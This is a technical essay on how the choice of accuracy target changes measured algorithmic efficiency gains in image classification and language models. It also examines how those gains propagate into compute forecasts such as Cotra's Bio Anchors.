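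The recipe also helped other old designs. A1 raised ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.4% to 81.5% and ResNet-152's from 78.3% to 82.0%. ResNet-152 reached 82.4% with A2 and stronger protection against overfitting. ResNet-18 gained only 1.7 points. EfficientNet-B0 gained nothing, because its designers had already trained it with modern methods.

Trained with the A1 recipe, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 both reach 80.4%, but EfficientNet-B2 uses about a quarter of the operations per image. The newer architecture therefore gives about a fourfold gain at a target that ResNet-50 could not reach with its original training. The sevenfold gain at ResNet-50-level accuracy came from both the recipe and the architecture.

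Bello and colleagues raised the accuracy of the older 200-layer ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2% by adding training methods one at a time, without changing the architecture. Longer training lowered accuracy until they added techniques against overfitting. The largest single gains came from softening the labels so that the network does not become overconfident (1.3 points) and from reducing the penalty on large weights once the other techniques were in place (1.5 points). Two small design changes from 2018 then raised accuracy to 83.4%.

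They then enlarged the network, reaching 84.0% with 350 layers and 84.4% with 420. Their operation counts for EfficientNet are twice those in the EfficientNet paper, which suggests that they count a multiplication and an addition separately. If each such pair counts as one operation, as in Hernandez and Brown, training the 350-layer and 420-layer networks for 350 epochs takes about 170 and 320 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

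EfficientNet-B6 also reaches 84.0%, with 1.8 times fewer operations than the 350-layer ResNet. With comparable recipes, the newer architecture's advantage was about fourfold at 80.4% and less than twofold at 84.0%. In the invented example, the advantage grew as the target rose. The two design changes in the larger ResNets explain some of the drop, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

The older design takes less time to train. The 350-layer ResNet ran each training step 2.7 times faster than EfficientNet-B6 on Google's TPU chips and 3.3 times faster on V100s, because EfficientNet's operations spend more time on memory access. Wightman and colleagues report 440 chip-hours for ResNet-50 under A1 and 608 for EfficientNet-B2. A laboratory that pays by the hour could therefore find the old design cheaper even at accuracy targets where the new one needs fewer FLOPs.

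The training recipe can also change which architecture looks better. Wightman and colleagues tuned one 300-epoch recipe for ResNet-50 and another for DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer of similar size. ResNet-50 was more accurate than DeiT-S under its own recipe (79.9% to 79.6%) but less accurate under the DeiT-S recipe (79.2% to 80.4%). An old network trained with a modern recipe tuned for another model may therefore be less accurate than it would be with its own, so the compute it uses to reach a given accuracy is an upper bound on what it needs.

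These recipes need more compute to improve accuracy, which fits the suggestion in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that better algorithms and more compute go together. Wightman and colleagues left two of their techniques out of the 100-epoch recipe because those techniques slow early learning and can hurt results in short runs. In Bello and colleagues' sequence, the extra epochs lowered accuracy until the new techniques were added. Neither a 90-epoch test nor a 350-epoch test with old methods would have shown the accuracy that longer training and the new techniques can reach together.

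### Costs that someone has paid

In 2021, RepVGG reached 80.5% top-1 accuracy in 200 epochs with about 26 billion operations per image. Ding and colleagues believe it was the first plain model above 80%, but it is plain only after training. During training it has the shortcuts and side branches that accounted for 2.75 points in their test, and a calculation then folds them into single layers without changing the output. This shows that a plain network can have weights that reach 80% accuracy, but not whether ordinary training of a plain network would find them.

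The runs below are the furthest that each kind of older model went in these experiments. Compute is relative to AlexNet's 90 epochs.

| Older model | Top-1 accuracy reached | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional AlexNet, expanded | 62.2% | about 5, judging by training time |
| VGG-16, 120 epochs | 72.2% | 27 |
| ResNet-152, standard recipe | 78.3% | 15 |
| ResNet-50, 600-epoch modern recipe | 80.4% | 35 |
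| ResNet with 420 layers, modern recipe and two design changes | 84.4% | 320 |

Researchers have reached the higher accuracy with residual networks. A 2015 design passes 80% with its structure unchanged and 84% with small changes. For 2021 methods, the equation predicts that reaching 84% takes about 220 times AlexNet's compute, close to the 170 times that the 350-layer ResNet used. For 2015 methods it predicts about 2 million times, which no training run has tested. If both figures are right, newer recipes, better rules for enlarging networks and two small design changes together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 10,000, with the basic architecture unchanged.

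Even these ResNets didn't match the best classifiers of their day. Bello and colleagues reported that the ImageNet record in early 2021 was 90.2%, set by a system that used extra images. Their own ResNet reached 86.2% with 130 million extra images labeled by an EfficientNet that was 88.4% accurate. Because the ResNet learned from a newer architecture's labels, its accuracy isn't an independent test of what the older methods could do.

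The reverse test has not been run at large scale for AlexNet and VGG. The expanded AlexNet stopped below 63% top-1 accuracy, and the oldest model in Wightman and colleagues' recipe comparisons is ResNet. A VGG network might pass 75% with 600 epochs of modern training, but these experiments give no estimate of the compute needed to reach 80%. The 97,000-fold figure for 2012 methods is an extrapolation to about 300 times the compute of the largest run in the table, and it passes through a range where deeper plain networks have done worse than shallower ones.

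## Gains measured at targets above ResNet-50 accuracy

Researchers have tested newer networks at accuracies far above ResNet-50's, which shows how the efficiency gain changes at high accuracy. Most recorded training time rather than FLOP, and that choice affects the measured gain at least as much as the choice of target does.

### ImageNet at about 84.7%

EfficientNet-B7 is the largest network in the 2019 EfficientNet family. It reached 84.3% top-1 accuracy in the original paper, and later training with different image distortions raised this to 84.7%. Two papers from early 2021 describe networks that match its accuracy and train much faster. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021) introduced NFNets, a variant of ResNet that drops batch normalization and instead limits each weight adjustment relative to the size of the weights.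 In *EfficientNetV2*, Tan and Le (2021) ran an automated search that rewarded fast training as well as accuracy, then trained the resulting networks on small images first and larger ones later.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Epochs | Listed operations per image | Estimated operations per training image | Hours on 32 TPU cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.7% | 350 | 38 billion | 38 billion | 139 |
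| NFNet-F1 | 84.7% | 360 | 36 billion | 17 billion | 20 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.1% | 350 | 24 billion | 7.6 billion | 13 |

The hours and listed operations come from Tan and Le. The estimates in the fifth column are new, and they are needed because the listed counts describe test images, while both 2021 networks train on smaller ones. NFNet-F1 trains on images 224 pixels wide and classifies test images 320 pixels wide. Operations grow with image area, so a training image takes about 49% of the listed count. EfficientNetV2-M trains in four stages, and the paper's rule for image size gives widths of 128, 212, 296 and 380 pixels. With test images 480 pixels wide, the average training image takes this fraction of the listed operations:

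$$\frac{128^2 + 212^2 + 296^2 + 380^2}{4 \times 480^2} \approx 0.32$$

The estimate for B7 assumes that it trained at its full test size, as the original EfficientNets did.

From EfficientNet's publication in May 2019 to the two later papers is 21 and 23 months. Each way of counting cost gives its own efficiency factor and doubling time:

| Cost measure | B7 to NFNet-F1 | Doubling time | B7 to EfficientNetV2-M | Doubling time |
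|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed operations × epochs | 1.0 | no real gain | 1.6 | 35 months |
| Estimated training FLOP | 2.1 | 20 months | 5.0 | 10 months |
| Training time, from Tan and Le | 7.0 | 7.5 months | 10.7 | 6.7 months |
| Time per training step on a TPU, from Brock and colleagues | 8.7 | 6.7 months | not measured | not measured |

None of these measurements is a monetary cost, and the ratio of training times depends on the chip. On V100 GPUs, Brock and colleagues report 1,753 milliseconds per training step for B7 and 134 for NFNet-F1, a ratio of about 13.

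As Bello and colleagues also found, EfficientNets reduce operations more than they reduce time. They rely on depthwise convolutions, in which each filter looks at only one channel of the image data, and Tan and Le found that these often can't make full use of modern chips. B7's large images also fill the chip's memory, which forces small batches. Brock and colleagues instead accepted more operations wherever the hardware could do them without taking longer.

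The same mismatch affects lower targets. In their measurements, EfficientNet-B0 takes 51 milliseconds per training step on a TPU and ResNet-50 takes 42, although B0 uses about a tenth of the operations. EfficientNet-B1 is larger than B0, so its steps should take at least as long. If both networks process the same number of images per step, training B1 for 71 epochs instead of ResNet-50's 90 would roughly offset its slower steps, and the sevenfold gain in FLOP at ResNet-50-level accuracy would be almost no gain in time.

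### Why a two-year span is fragile

Over only 21 or 23 months, small errors can change the doubling time substantially. If the fivefold gain in FLOP were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time would be 7 or 17 months instead of 10. The starting date is also uncertain, because the recipe that took B7 to 84.7% came out after the network. Starting six months later would cut every doubling time in the table by more than a quarter.

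The result also depends on how the older network was trained. When Tan and Le retrained B7 with their method of gradually enlarging the images during training, its training time fell from 139 hours to 54 and its accuracy rose to 85.0%. The training method therefore accounts for a factor of about 2.6 in the 10.7-fold gain, and the architecture for the remaining factor of about 4. For EfficientNet-B6, the next size down, simply reducing the width of the training images from 512 pixels to 380 raised accuracy from 84.3% to 84.6% and made training up to 2.2 times faster.

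All these figures exclude the search for EfficientNetV2, which sampled up to 1,000 candidate networks and trained each for about 10 epochs on smaller images. The search therefore took up to about 10,000 epochs, compared with 350 for the final training run.

The training FLOP estimate also provides a check on Erdil and Besiroglu's equation at a hard target. EfficientNetV2-M's training run used an estimated 39 times AlexNet's compute. For 85.1% accuracy with 2021 methods, the equation's published coefficients give about 2,600 times AlexNet's compute. That is nearly 70 times the estimate, whereas the error at easy targets is in the opposite direction. One reason may be that Erdil and Besiroglu left out networks found by architecture search.

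### Neighbouring targets on ImageNet

Tan and Le list training times for several sizes of each network family, so the families can be compared at more than one accuracy target on the same chips. The table below interpolates between the listed sizes, assuming that the logarithm of training time rises linearly with accuracy from one size to the next.

| Target (top-1) | EfficientNet, 2019 | NFNet, 2021 | EfficientNetV2, 2021 | Factor for NFNet | Factor for EfficientNetV2 |
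|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.9% | 52 hours | 11 hours | 7.1 hours | 4.7 | 7.3 |
| 84.3% | 75 hours | 15 hours | 8.7 hours | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 84.7% | 139 hours | 20 hours | 10.6 hours | 7.0 | 13 |
| 85.1% | none listed | 36 hours | 13 hours | none | none |

The gain grows with the target for both new families, as in the invented example. When the target rises by less than one percentage point, the gain increases by half for NFNet and by about four fifths for EfficientNetV2. The doubling time shortens from 9.4 to 7.5 months for NFNet and from 8.0 to 6.2 months for EfficientNetV2. Going from B5 at 83.7% to B7 at 84.7% multiplies the older family's training time by 3.2, while EfficientNetV2 gains 1.2 points with 1.8 times the training time.

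Small differences in accuracy change the measured gain substantially because the curves are so steep. Between B6 and B7, a tenth of a point in accuracy corresponds to a difference of about 17% in training time, and published accuracies for B6 range from 84.0% to 84.6%, depending on the training recipe. If B6 is taken to reach 84.6% in about 34 hours, EfficientNetV2's advantage over the 2019 family at that accuracy shrinks to about 3.4-fold. The advantage grows with the accuracy target for the networks as Tan and Le list them, but a better recipe for the 2019 family could flatten or reverse that trend.

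EfficientNets can reach 85.1%, although their entry at that target is missing. Brock and colleagues list a larger one, B8, at 85.8% with a later training recipe, but give no training time for it.

Above 85%, enlarging a network trained on the standard images becomes a poor way to raise accuracy, which Tan and Le attribute to severe overfitting. The NFNet with 85.9% accuracy took 126 hours to train, while EfficientNetV2-M reached 86.2% in 15 hours, about an eighth of the time, after first training on the full ImageNet collection of about 13 million images. This comparison breaks the rule that both networks train on the same data.

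### Three targets on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a much smaller test than ImageNet, with 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels wide, in ten classes. Of these, 50,000 are for training. A run can take seconds, so a researcher can repeat it hundreds of times and vary one thing at a time. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) gives a separate training method for each of three accuracy targets, and reports each method's FLOP and its training time on one A100 GPU.

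| Target | Epochs | Time | Training FLOP | Older method for comparison | Speed-up in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 9.9 | 3.29 s | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | earlier record, 6.3 s | 1.9 |
| 95% | 15 | 10.4 s | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | none given | none given |
| 96% | 40 | 46.3 s | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ | standard ResNet-18 run | 5 to 10 |

The three methods use the same basic network, made wider for 95% accuracy and both wider and deeper for 96%. Going from 94% to 96% takes 20 times the FLOP. Across the three methods, error is roughly proportional to FLOP to the power −0.14. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* found a similar exponent, −0.11, for published ImageNet networks.

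The speed-ups of 1.9 at 94% and 5 to 10 at 96% are measured against different kinds of baseline, so they don't show that the gain grows with the target. The baseline at 94% is a method that its designer had already tuned for speed, while the one at 96% is an ordinary ResNet-18 run whose length Jordan mentions only in passing. Part of the 1.9 also comes from compiling the program, which doesn't change the mathematics. Without compiling, the run takes 3.83 seconds and the speed-up is 1.6. That run is 4.8 times as fast as Jordan's own plain starting recipe, which takes 18.3 seconds to reach 94%.

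All three methods reach their accuracy targets only by averaging the network's predictions over six shifted or mirrored copies of each test image. Without this averaging, they score 93.2%, 94.4% and 95.6%. The ResNet-18 run reaches 96.0% without it, and Jordan thinks it would probably beat the 96% method if it also used averaging.

The longest comparison goes back to 2011, when the most accurate CIFAR-10 method reached 80.5% and used 26 times as many FLOPs as the current 94% method. At a target of 80.5%, the efficiency factor is therefore at least 26, and probably much more, since the current method reaches that accuracy partway through its run. The 96% method also uses only about three quarters of the FLOPs that the 2011 method used.

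### One technique at four accuracies

The cleanest evidence on how the accuracy target affects measured gains comes from tests of a single technique. Training programs commonly mirror a random half of the images in each epoch so that the network sees objects facing both ways. Because the choice is random, the network often sees the same version of an image for several epochs in a row. Jordan instead alternated the two versions of each image after the first epoch and changed nothing else. Jordan then fitted a power-law curve to the random method's results at 10, 20, 40 and 80 epochs, and used it to estimate how many epochs that method would need to match each accuracy that alternation reached. Each result is an average of 400 runs.

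| Accuracy reached | Epochs with alternating flips | Epochs with random flips | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.28% | 10 | about 11.5 | 1.15 |
| 93.87% | 20 | about 25 | 1.27 |
| 94.07% | 40 | about 55 | 1.38 |
| 94.16% | 80 | about 162 | 2.02 |

These accuracies were measured without averaging over copies of the test images. The network, data and hardware are the same in every row, and each epoch takes nearly the same compute, so the factor is almost purely a ratio of training compute. It rises from 1.15 to 2.02 as the target goes up by less than one point. Most of the rise comes in the last row, where accuracy with random flips is close to its plateau, having gained only 0.10 points between 40 and 80 epochs.

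That last factor is also the least certain, because random flips never reached 94.16% within the 80 epochs that Jordan tried, so the 162 epochs are an extrapolation. In the middle of the range, the result also depends on the method of interpolation. Drawing straight lines between the measured points, instead of fitting a power law, would raise the 27% speed-up at 20 epochs to about 50%. With averaging over test copies, the factor rises from 1.05 to 1.21 to 1.36 and then falls to 1.32. At 80 epochs, however, the two versions differ by only 0.017 points, which is about the size of the measurement error.

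The target matters more when the baseline has no mirroring. This baseline, which still averages over test copies, reaches 94.04% after 40 epochs and only 94.06% after 80. The network with alternating flips reaches 94.02% in 10 epochs, so the gain at a 94.0% target is nearly fourfold. Raising the target by 0.1 points to 94.1% makes the gain at least sevenfold, because the baseline is still below that target after 80 epochs while the network with alternating flips needs about 11. The gain at 94.1% may have no upper limit.

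### Learning curves that cross

In these examples the better method wins at every target, and only the size of its lead changes. Sometimes the order changes as well. Cutout, a technique that blanks out a square patch of each training image, makes learning harder at first but protects against overfitting. Jordan tested the same network with and without it, using alternating flips and averaging over test copies:

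| Epochs | Accuracy without Cutout | Accuracy with Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.02% | 92.81% |
| 20 | 94.65% | 94.17% |
| 40 | 94.82% | 94.90% |
| 80 | 94.87% | 95.24% |

At a 94% target, training without Cutout needs about half as many epochs. At 95%, only training with Cutout reaches the target within 80 epochs. A study using the 94% target would therefore report that Cutout makes training less efficient, while one using 95% would report a gain but couldn't measure its size. Each row is a separate run with its learning rate planned for that length, so the reversal doesn't come from stopping long runs early.

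ImageNet networks behave similarly. Tan and Le trained one network with weak and strong image distortions at several image sizes. On images 128 pixels wide, the network reached 78.3% accuracy with weak distortion and 77.7% with strong distortion. On images 300 pixels wide, which take about five times the operations, strong distortion gave the higher accuracy, 83.2% compared with 82.5%. These differences are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs.

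Dahl and colleagues, who designed AlgoPerf, treat crossing training curves as a basic problem in comparing training methods. If one method leads early and the other leads late, which one is faster depends on the target. This is one reason AlgoPerf uses fixed error rates as targets.

### Why benchmarks set high targets

The benchmark designers also set the target near the best accuracy that the network or task allowed. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* explains that measuring speed alone is risky because very large batches and low-precision arithmetic speed up image processing but can stop a network from reaching its usual accuracy. Training in plain 16-bit arithmetic fails unless the program rescales the error signal, and training in 8-bit arithmetic generally failed with the methods of the time. Adam, a popular method for adjusting weights,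 reduces the error on training images quickly but sometimes leaves the network less accurate on new ones. With a low target, all of these would look like improvements, because a network can reach the target before the loss of accuracy shows.

A fast method may not reach a high target in every run. The DAWNBench analysis reran several of the fastest ImageNet entries five times each. One reached the 93% target in four runs and another in three. Both entries began with small images and enlarged them during training. Tan and Le refined this technique for EfficientNetV2 by adjusting the strength of the distortions to the image size, which raised final accuracy from 84.3% to 85.1% in their tests. Both versions would meet a target of 84%, but only the refined one would meet 85%.

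MLPerf, an industry benchmark that began in 2018, times how long systems take to train a given network. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), its designers knew that lower accuracy targets would make entries cheaper to run, but chose high ones to prevent shortcuts that harm the final result. They were also concerned about noise. Five runs of ResNet-50 that differed only in their random starting values varied much more in accuracy during the first 30 epochs than later. Hernandez and Brown's networks mostly reached AlexNet-level accuracy within those early epochs, so a single run at that target gives a less reliable measure of training compute than the list of epochs suggests.

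Accuracy rises so slowly near a model's maximum that a slightly unlucky run needs many more epochs to reach a target there. MLPerf set some targets slightly below published results so that runs would reach them consistently. The first version's target for ResNet-50 was 74.9% top-1 accuracy, 1.2 points below what PyTorch's standard recipe achieves. Hernandez and Brown's two targets had no such margin.

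Benchmarks also differ in what counts as reaching the target. Jordan requires only that the average over many runs be at least 94%. The average is 94.01% and individual runs vary by about 0.13 points, so nearly half of them fall below 94%. Requiring every run to reach 94% would increase the recorded training time without any change in the algorithm.

DAWNBench and MLPerf set a single target for each image classification task, and AlgoPerf sets one per network, so their results can't show how a gain varies with the accuracy target. The comparisons above that cover several targets date from 2021 for ImageNet and 2024 for CIFAR-10.

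## How the target changes headline multipliers and forecasts

Most readers see an efficiency factor after someone has multiplied it by the growth in computing budgets or extrapolated it decades ahead. Both steps enlarge any difference that the choice of accuracy target makes.

### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown estimate that the "effective compute" of the largest AI training runs grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, in a passage they describe as more speculative than the rest of their paper. They multiply the 300,000-fold growth in the compute used in those runs by 25, because by 2018 ShuffleNet v2 needed 25 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy.

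Hernandez and Brown define effective compute as how much more compute the methods of 2012, scaled up, would have needed to match the capabilities of 2018. That is a frontier gain, while their 25-fold saving is a catch-up gain. Multiplying 25 by 300,000 therefore assumes that a saving measured at AlexNet's accuracy also holds for runs 300,000 times larger and in other fields, since the largest runs of the period trained programs to play Go and the video game Dota 2 or to process language. Hernandez and Brown thought 25 was probably too low for those fields. AlphaZero matched the Go program AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute about a year later, and OpenAI's Dota program regained its earlier skill with 5 times less after two months, though each gain came from a single research group over a short period.

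The table below gives the estimate for different halving times over the same 72 months. Only the first row is Hernandez and Brown's, and the rest are illustrations. The last column gives algorithms' share of the growth, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Basis | Halving time (months) | Efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-level, as measured | 15.5 | 25 | 7.5 million | 20% |
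| ResNet-50-level, recalculated | 15 | 28 | 8.4 million | 21% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted rate | 9 | 256 | 77 million | 31% |
| Their 60% target | 7.72 | 640 | 190 million | 34% |
| Their 84% target | 5.35 | 11,000 | 3.4 billion | 43% |
| Their 88% target | 0.67 | 2 × 10³² | 7 × 10³⁷ | 86% |

The two targets that Hernandez and Brown measured give nearly the same product. The product at the 84% target is 450 times larger than theirs, but only part of that difference comes from the target. Switching from their retrained networks to Erdil and Besiroglu's equation multiplies the result by 26 even at an easy target, and raising the target from 60% to 84% multiplies it by another 17 or 18.

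The 3.4 billion figure isn't credible. It relies on the equation's untested prediction that 2012 methods would need 450 million times AlexNet's compute to reach 84%. It also conflicts with the definition of effective compute, under which the old method can use extra data to avoid overfitting. More images raise the accuracy ceiling and lengthen the halving time at 84% towards the 8.1 months that the equation gives when the ceiling doesn't move. In the 88% row, the equation predicts that 2012 methods never reach the target, so the multiplier is meaningless.

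The 77 million-fold estimate is more defensible, but its range is very wide. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months would give an efficiency gain between 7-fold and 1.3 million-fold over the six years, and growth in effective compute between 2 million-fold and 380 billion-fold. Hernandez and Brown's figure falls within that range.

### Dollars instead of FLOP

Measuring dollars instead of FLOP can change a headline figure as much as changing the accuracy target does. At ResNet-50-level accuracy, Hernandez and Brown report a 10-fold gain in FLOP over four years, or about 7-fold with consistent counting. They also cite the DAWNBench contest, whose entrants cut the dollar cost of reaching almost the same accuracy 184-fold within a year of its announcement. (Their paper dates the cheapest run to September 2017, two months before the contest opened, which is probably a slip.) A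 184-fold cut is 7.5 halvings, or at least one every 1.6 months, while FLOP halved about every 15 months. The two rates differ about ninefold, nearly as much as the rates for Erdil and Besiroglu's easiest and hardest targets, although the accuracy hardly changed.

The dollar cost reflects better chips and cheaper cloud rental, but also lower-precision arithmetic and faster low-level routines, which Hernandez and Brown's FLOP count leaves out. Dividing 184 by 7 doesn't give the share due to hardware, because the FLOP comparison starts with a network from December 2015 and the dollar comparison starts with the contest's first entry, which may simply have been wasteful.

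A laboratory with a fixed budget wants efficiency gains measured in dollars, but a forecaster who projects chip prices separately needs them measured in FLOPs, because a rate in dollars would count the fall in chip prices twice.

### The 16-month figure in the Bio Anchors forecast

The best-known forecast to use Hernandez and Brown's rate keeps these terms separate. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, uses comparisons with the human brain and evolution to guess how much compute training such a system would take. It then projects the price of compute, companies' spending on it, and the algorithmic progress that reduces the amount needed. It forecasts that human-level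 AI will arrive when companies' budgets cover the compute needed, which her central estimate puts in the 2050s.

Cotra's main source for steady algorithmic progress was the 16-month halving time. She also considered linear-programming software, whose solving times halved every 13 months over 21 years, and Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields, which Paul Christiano told her was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, with the compute requirement halving every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the biological comparison, until the total gain reaches 100-fold to 100,000-fold.

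Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, quotes Cotra's reasons for adjusting the rate of algorithmic progress. Image classification and linear programming are narrow problems with clear benchmarks that many researchers can work on directly. No one had trained a transformative model, so progress towards one had to come indirectly, from techniques developed for other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust the rate, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecasting model.

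All of these reasons concern the kind of task, not the accuracy at which Hernandez and Brown had measured progress. Considering the accuracy target would have pushed her the other way, because a low target can hide progress. She allowed separately for "breakthrough" progress, which lowers the requirement from impossible to feasible. That resembles reaching an accuracy that the old methods can't, where no efficiency factor exists.

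Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) brought her median date for transformative AI forward to 2040. She wrote that her projections of algorithms, chip prices and spending had been "simple trendline forecasts" that she hadn't put much thought into, and proposed linking future progress to investment in research. Her most important change was to the definition of the goal, since she now thought automating AI research alone could be enough. She also raised her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold.

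A faster halving time wasn't among the main changes. In the comments, a reader asked whether Cotra still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years. The reader had heard from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI and others that newer data suggested one year. Another commenter replied that Hernandez and Brown seemed to be the only source on the question. This commenter noted that even their 16 months was notably faster than Cotra's assumption, but somewhat agreed with her reasons for caution.

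### Did the easy target cause the error?

By 2026 a date in the 2050s seemed too late to most forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten published a retrospective on what had gone wrong. It relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. In those data, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, including a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, including a 1.3-fold gain from algorithms. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model forecasts artificial general intelligence in 2030 instead of 2043.

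Astral Codex Ten argues that Cotra's source gave too slow a rate of progress because it used an easy target, AlexNet-level accuracy. It says later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and advancing the frontier of AI is hard.

This explanation overstates the effect of the target. Cotra's figure is a gain of 1.3-fold a year, while Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time is equivalent to 1.7-fold. Her own downward adjustment from 1.7 to 1.3 accounts for about three tenths of the gap between 1.3 and 3 on a logarithmic scale. The "order of magnitude" appears to come from Erdil and Besiroglu's unreliable 88% row, and even at an easy 60% target their equation gives 2.9-fold a year. The threefold figure also matches a rate that Epoch AI's researchers estimated for language models, but a language-model rate is weak evidence about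 harder image-classification targets.

The choice of rate still matters to the forecast. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap that Bio Anchors had to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. Suppose that everything except algorithms grows 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3) and that all rates stay constant. Cotra's own model is more complicated, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive such a forecast is to the rate.

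| Source of the algorithmic rate | Gain from algorithms per year | Total growth per year | Years to gain 10¹²-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown, AlexNet-level | 1.7 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, fitted rate | 2.5 | 7.0 | 14 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 84% target | 4.7 | 13 | 11 |

Taking the 16-month rate at face value would have moved the forecast date about four years earlier, and using the nine-month rate would have moved it another four years. Choosing between the rate at the 84% target and the fitted rate changes the date by about three years, and this is the choice on which the two image-classification papers leave the most doubt.

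Other explanations of the error don't involve the rate. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays a point from commenter David Schneider-Joseph about Cotra's starting value. She had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain, using comparisons such as kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Most of those comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020. An error in the starting value shifts the whole forecast by a fixed number of years, while the effect of an error in the rate grows with time.

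### Language models

The idea that progress is faster at hard targets has better support from language models than from the image-classification table, though researchers disagree about what they are measuring. The 2024 study that Anson Ho co-wrote found that the compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year. Epoch AI now gives a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for that rate, wider than the one originally published.

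*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports a much faster rate. Scher fitted a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their capability, and found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The target isn't the only reason the two studies' results differ. Ho's study covers 2012 to 2023 and only the initial stage of training, while Scher's also includes the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or a reasoner.

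The effect of the target shows up within Scher's data. In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the slopes for capability levels 30, 35 and 40 work out at about 17-fold, 26-fold and 17-fold a year. The 30,000-fold outlier that Epoch AI's essay sets aside is for a level of 45, apparently the next step on the same scale. Erdil and Besiroglu's five targets also show a stable rate over most of the range and a much higher one at the top, but in Scher's data the cause is the short period covered. Models have only just reached the highest levels, so the line spans a few months and annualising it magnifies chance variation. In an extreme case from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute, which annualises to 5¹², or 244 million-fold. Hernandez and Brown's Dota result, fivefold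 in two months, would annualise to 15,625-fold.

Epoch AI's 2025 paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also by Ho and colleagues, put many benchmarks on a common scale. According to Epoch AI's essay on software progress, the paper's main method gave a sixfold efficiency gain a year, a simpler regression gave 20-fold and direct comparison of models gave 10-fold. The essay puts individual estimates between 2-fold and 400-fold a year, equivalent to halving times of 12 months and 1.4 months. The method, the choice of models and the capability level all contribute to this range, but these summary figures don't show how much each contributes.

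Controlled experiments come closer to isolating the effect of scale. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the innovations it tested reduce compute by the same factor at any scale, and by less than 10-fold combined. The large gains came from switching to the Transformer and better balancing model size with the amount of training text, both of which save more compute in larger runs. Reaching a demanding capability target usually takes a large run, so these gains appear there but not at an easy target. However, the figures for the largest runs are extrapolations.

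Steven Byrnes draws a different conclusion from the same experiments in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If researchers adopted it in 2018 and then only built bigger models, a fitted rate would still show a tenfold improvement over those seven years without any new algorithm. Byrnes therefore considers Ho's eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of the method. Byrnes guesses that improvements to the core algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the better balance, amount to less than 10-fold, or around 30% a year. Cotra assumed the same rate, but Byrnes's estimate leaves out better training data, and Byrnes says the post was written quickly by a non-expert.

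The post also breaks down a dollar comparison like DAWNBench's. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small program for training language models, can now produce a model that matches GPT-2 on one set of tests for $73, a 600-fold reduction and a halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6-fold, better core algorithms for 5-fold, better use of the chips for 2.5-fold and better data for 8-fold. If so, the cost of reaching the same target would have halved about every 13 months without the cheaper hardware, and every three years with better core algorithms alone.

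Low targets can also exaggerate progress in language models, the reverse of Erdil and Besiroglu's concern. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and studies usually count only the small model's compute. According to Epoch AI's essay, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's performance for 3% of the compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it can't supply one that no larger model has reached, so it raises the catch-up gain but not the frontier gain.

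### Reporting without a single target

A study that records accuracy after every epoch can report efficiency factors at several targets with no extra training, but older networks drop out as the target rises. Hernandez and Brown had sixteen networks at AlexNet-level accuracy and two at ResNet-50-level accuracy, so a table of factors can look more complete than the data behind it. Combining the factors into a single rate also requires weighting the targets, and different weights would give a different rate. Scher gives higher capability levels more weight, partly because they matter more and partly because researchers now rarely build or test weak models, which leaves gaps in the data at low levels.

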